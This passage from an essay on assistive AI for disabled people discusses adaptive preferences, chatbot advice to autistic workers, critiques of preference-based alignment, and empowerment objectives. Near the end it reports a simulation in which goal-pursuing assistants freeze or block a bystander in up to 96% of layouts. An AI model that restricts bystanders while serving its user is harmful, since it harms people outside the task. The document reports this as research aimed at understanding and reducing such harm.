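The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), tried to keep the idea of adaptive preferences without the contempt. Roughly, Khader thinks outsiders have reason to question a preference if it meets three conditions:

- It conflicts with basic flourishing, for example because the person doesn't eat enough.
- The person formed it in conditions that made flourishing difficult.
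- The person would probably change it if conditions improved and they had a chance to think it over.

When a preference meets the conditions, that is a reason to talk to the person rather than overrule them. The woman's preference meets the first condition if she is losing weight, and it meets the second because she has had ten years of short visits. The robot can help to test the third by serving her unhurried meals for a week, if she agrees, and then asking again. If she still wants the snack, her carers should believe her, though they might look for a more nourishing one.

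By contrast, a man might turn down a feeding arm because he enjoys the company of the friend who feeds him. He eats well, so his preference does not meet the first condition, even if an engineer wishes he were more independent.

The word "flourishing" is the weak point, because somebody has to decide what it includes. If it includes walking or hearing, the preferences of every contented disabled person become suspect again. The conditions are safer if flourishing is limited to a short list that disabled people themselves would accept, such as food, safety and company.

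*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that the label covers several states of mind, and that the differences matter to anyone who wants to help. The woman may not realise that the robot has time for a full meal, in which case she needs information. She may feel that she doesn't deserve one, in which case a friend might help more than information would. Or she may fear that the council will cancel her carer's visits if the robot does too well. In that case her preference hasn't shrunk, and she needs the council to promise that the visits will continue.

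Even a perceptive professional will often be wrong about who has adapted. Suppose 100 people ask for short meals, ten of them because they have learned to expect little. A therapist correctly suspects eight of the ten, but also suspects 18 of the other 90. Overruling all 26 would wrong the 18 who really do want short meals, more than twice as many people as it would help. Offering all 26 a week of longer meals would do the 18 very little harm, since they could say no.

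### Advice that users liked and a specialist doubted

In real cases it can be hard even to agree on what counts as a benefit. Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic people to put their own questions about communication at work to two chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and a graduate student with three years of work experience wrote the other's replies. Participants had two conversations of up to ten minutes with each chatbot and believed that both were automated.

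Nine of the 11 participants preferred GPT-4 to the student. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its helpfulness at 5.75 on average and the student's at 4.2. They also felt that it understood them better. The student took longer to reply and wrote less, but GPT-4 still scored higher with the last five participants, for whom the researchers matched its speed and length to the student's.

A counsellor and job coach who specialises in neurodivergent people then spent two and a half hours reviewing the conversations. She found much of GPT-4's advice similar to her own, but some of it worried her. GPT-4 told people to be approachable without explaining what that involves. Some of its advice depended on difficult conversations going well, which could leave someone unprepared if a manager refused their request for adjustments. It also told a veterinary assistant to always put the patient's wellbeing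 and satisfaction first, which the counsellor thought could lead the assistant to overwork.

The participants and the counsellor judged advice by different standards. *It's the only thing I can trust* describes a practitioner's role as encouraging a workable amount of conformity to the workplace, while participants wanted something on their side that would help them understand an unfamiliar world. The researchers conclude that whoever decides which advice is "good" puts one party's interests ahead of another's.

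That is true, but the standards overlap more than this suggests. The counsellor objected to some of the advice because it ignored how autistic people communicate, and to some because it served the employer. Researchers could also test her worry about optimism by following people for a few months to see whose requests for adjustments succeeded and how those who were refused coped. This study ended with the ratings and one specialist's opinion, so it can't show whether the advice helped anyone at work.

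The participants' preference also depended on their alternatives. Five of them felt they had no other help with communication at work. One explained that the chatbot was the only thing she could trust because not every company is inclusive. She was both recommending the chatbot and complaining about employers, but a preference-learning algorithm would record only the recommendation.

Later research has found similar disagreements among autistic people themselves. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports on 345,000 responses from six language models to questions such as whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. When the user mentioned being autistic, the models more often advised avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found this advice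 affirming. Others found it infantilising and worried that it would discourage people from meeting their social needs.

The models included GPT-4o-mini and other systems that newer ones now outperform, so the exact pattern may have changed. Such advice could also change the preferences of people who follow it, since someone who stays at home for long enough may come to prefer it.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts by self-identified autistic people. These users valued ChatGPT for organising tasks, managing emotions and translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating, but the researchers also saw risks to users' agency. People who post about a chatbot may not be typical of those who use it, and the posts again don't show whether users were better off.

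Better advice for autistic people may also be the wrong goal. Andrew Begel, one of the researchers in the 2024 study, suggests that a specially trained chatbot might avoid bad advice, but he doubts that everyone in the autism community would embrace it (Carnegie Mellon University, *People with autism turn to ChatGPT for advice on workplace issues*, 2024). *NeuroBridge* (2025) argues that most such tools encourage autistic people to adapt to dominant social norms. The tool it presents uses a language model to help non-autistic people understand autistic ways of communicating.

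### The case against preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems in general should not aim to satisfy preferences. They criticise four ideas that engineers often accept together: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

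The central objection to relying on stated preferences is that people construct them from values and reasons. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want in new situations. For example, a woman who picks a snack in the evening because she values her phone call with her daughter might happily have a long lunch. A robot that has learned only that she prefers short meals would never suggest one.

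Some values are also hard to compare. Suppose a man can't decide between eating with a robot, which gives him privacy, and eating with a carer, which gives him company. If he has to choose, he picks each about half the time. The Bradley–Terry rule therefore gives the two options equal scores, and predicts that raising the robot's score by 1 point would make him pick it 73% of the time. But he may be as torn as before, because a slightly faster fork doesn't help him decide how much company to give up for privacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, which a single score can't represent.

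They add that preferences adapt to what is available and depend on other people. If someone's preferences change in an oppressive setting, the new ones are no better informed than the old ones, and neither set is obviously the right one for an assistive system to satisfy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's role. A general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. It would stay uncertain about what the person wants, help them think through hard choices without pretending to know the answer, give weight to their deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and respect other people. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards.

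The argument is weaker when a system is learning how fast to move a fork. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work well in a narrow setting, where people are willing to trade one value against another. Most of the preference learning that engineers have tested on assistive devices fits this description. The problems begin when a system uses the same method to decide how long a meal should last, who should be there, or whether the person should go out.

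### Preferences as a check on paternalism

Disabled people have experienced a great deal of paternalism, or interference with their choices for their own good, which is the best reason to be wary of replacing their preferences with a standard of good assistance. The people with a stake in a feeding arm include its maker, its funder and clinicians, who are all more used to negotiating standards than the person who eats with it. If the arm is meant to satisfy her preferences, she can show that it has failed by saying so, but if it is meant to be a good assistant, the others can reply that it is one and that she is mistaken.

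Replacing a user's preferences with other people's judgement helps only if that judgement is better, and its record is poor. Prosthetists who watched people walk chose a stiffer prosthetic foot than the wearers wanted, and relatives often guess wrongly which treatment a patient would want. A user's preferences may be an imperfect measure of benefit, but the user can correct them with experience, for example after the next meal.

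For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant respects the user's autonomy and still has to learn what each person prefers. The disagreement is about what it should do when a user insists on something that is bad by the standard, as when a man with swallowing problems wants steak. The assistant could make sure he understands the risk and suggest cutting the steak smaller. Refusing to serve it would need a much stronger justification, since he is the one who would choke or have to live on purée.

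It seems reasonable to treat a refusal differently from a modest request. If the woman refuses a longer meal, the robot should stop. If she only asks for little, it can still occasionally offer more, because the offer takes nothing away from her. Offers can turn into nagging, so she should be able to set how often they come.

### Keeping options open

An assistant could also help people without knowing what they want, by increasing what they are able to do. Researchers call this ability empowerment. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it mathematically in 2005, and *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a goal for assistants.

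Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. With H again standing for uncertainty in bits,

control = H(outcome) − average of H(outcome | action)

The first term is high when many outcomes are possible, and the second is low when the person's action determines which one occurs. Empowerment is the highest value of the first term minus the second that any way of choosing actions could achieve.

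Suppose a wheelchair user is in a hallway with four doors. She can go through any of them or stay where she is, so she has five possible outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If boxes block two of the doors, three outcomes remain and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will move the boxes without asking where she wants to go. If the robot instead took her to the kitchen whatever she did, her empowerment would be zero, even if she usually wanted to go there.

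This figure is hard to calculate in realistic settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) therefore uses effective empowerment, which measures the control people have when they act as they currently do. The method did better than earlier ones in simulated tests with obstacles, and worked in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. The paper proves that increasing effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward under certain assumptions, including that their possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen.

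The shortcut brings back the problem of adaptive preferences. Suppose the woman in the hallway goes only to the kitchen and the bathroom, equally often, because boxes have blocked the garden door for years. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit if the robot clears the door but she doesn't try it, so the robot has no reason to clear it. Under the original definition, the robot would get credit as soon as it cleared the door.

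But the original definition counts a door to a broom cupboard as much as a door to the garden. Valuing the garden door more requires some idea of what matters to her, and her preferences are the obvious source. Philosophers who measure freedom face the same problem. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, discusses the risk that a ranking based on preferences will count adaptation as a gain in freedom, but argues that we need not replace people's actual preferences with "reasonable" ones.

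The best evidence from real users comes from programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. A language model estimates how likely each stretch of human-written code is, and the assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold.

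A communication aid could work the same way. Suppose someone writes "Could", and the aid predicts that the next words are "you" (90% likely), "please" (80%) and "open" (30%). The probability that all the predicted words so far are right is 90% after the first, 72% after the second and about 22% after the third. With a threshold of 50%, the aid would suggest "you please" and leave the user to write the verb. For someone who writes two words per minute, that would save about a minute.

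In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the empowering assistant to a strong alternative. The empowering assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often. In simulations, it nearly tripled a programmer's success rate compared with ordinary fine-tuning. These are good results, but Ellis and colleagues still relied partly on asking people which assistant they preferred.

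Programmers are also different from people who need help to speak. Predictable words can still be important. A communication aid might fill in "fine" after "I'm" because that word is so likely, even though the choice between "fine" and "in pain" matters most. And some people don't want more choices, as Jonathan Ko's reaction to the obstacle map showed.

### When helping one person restricts another

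*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. Moving a box out of the user's way could block the bystander. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The researchers then checked whether the bystander had less control than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less control, out of 100 for each row.

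| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two goals did not differ significantly in the first two rows, but inferring the user's goal was much worse for bystanders once the assistant could do more. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, so it freezes the bystander. The empowering assistant already accounts for those movements, so it has less reason to interfere.

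Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The user never needed to go there, so the assistant never moved the box.

These are simple simulations in which the bystander can't complain or adapt. A randomly acting assistant is also an odd baseline, because it may free people by accident and isn't the same as having no assistant. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real building. The mechanism is still plausible. A robot that parks a wheelchair conveniently for one care-home resident could easily block the corridor for another who uses a walking frame.

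Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new goal increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less. The researchers weighted the two people equally, and they say there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

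The choice of weights matters most when the disabled person is the bystander. One of the paper's examples is a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way. If a care home buys a robot to help its staff, the nurse is the user, and an objective of maximising only the nurse's empowerment does not protect the residents'. Even with equal weights, the robot would reduce a resident's control whenever doing so increased the nurse's by more.
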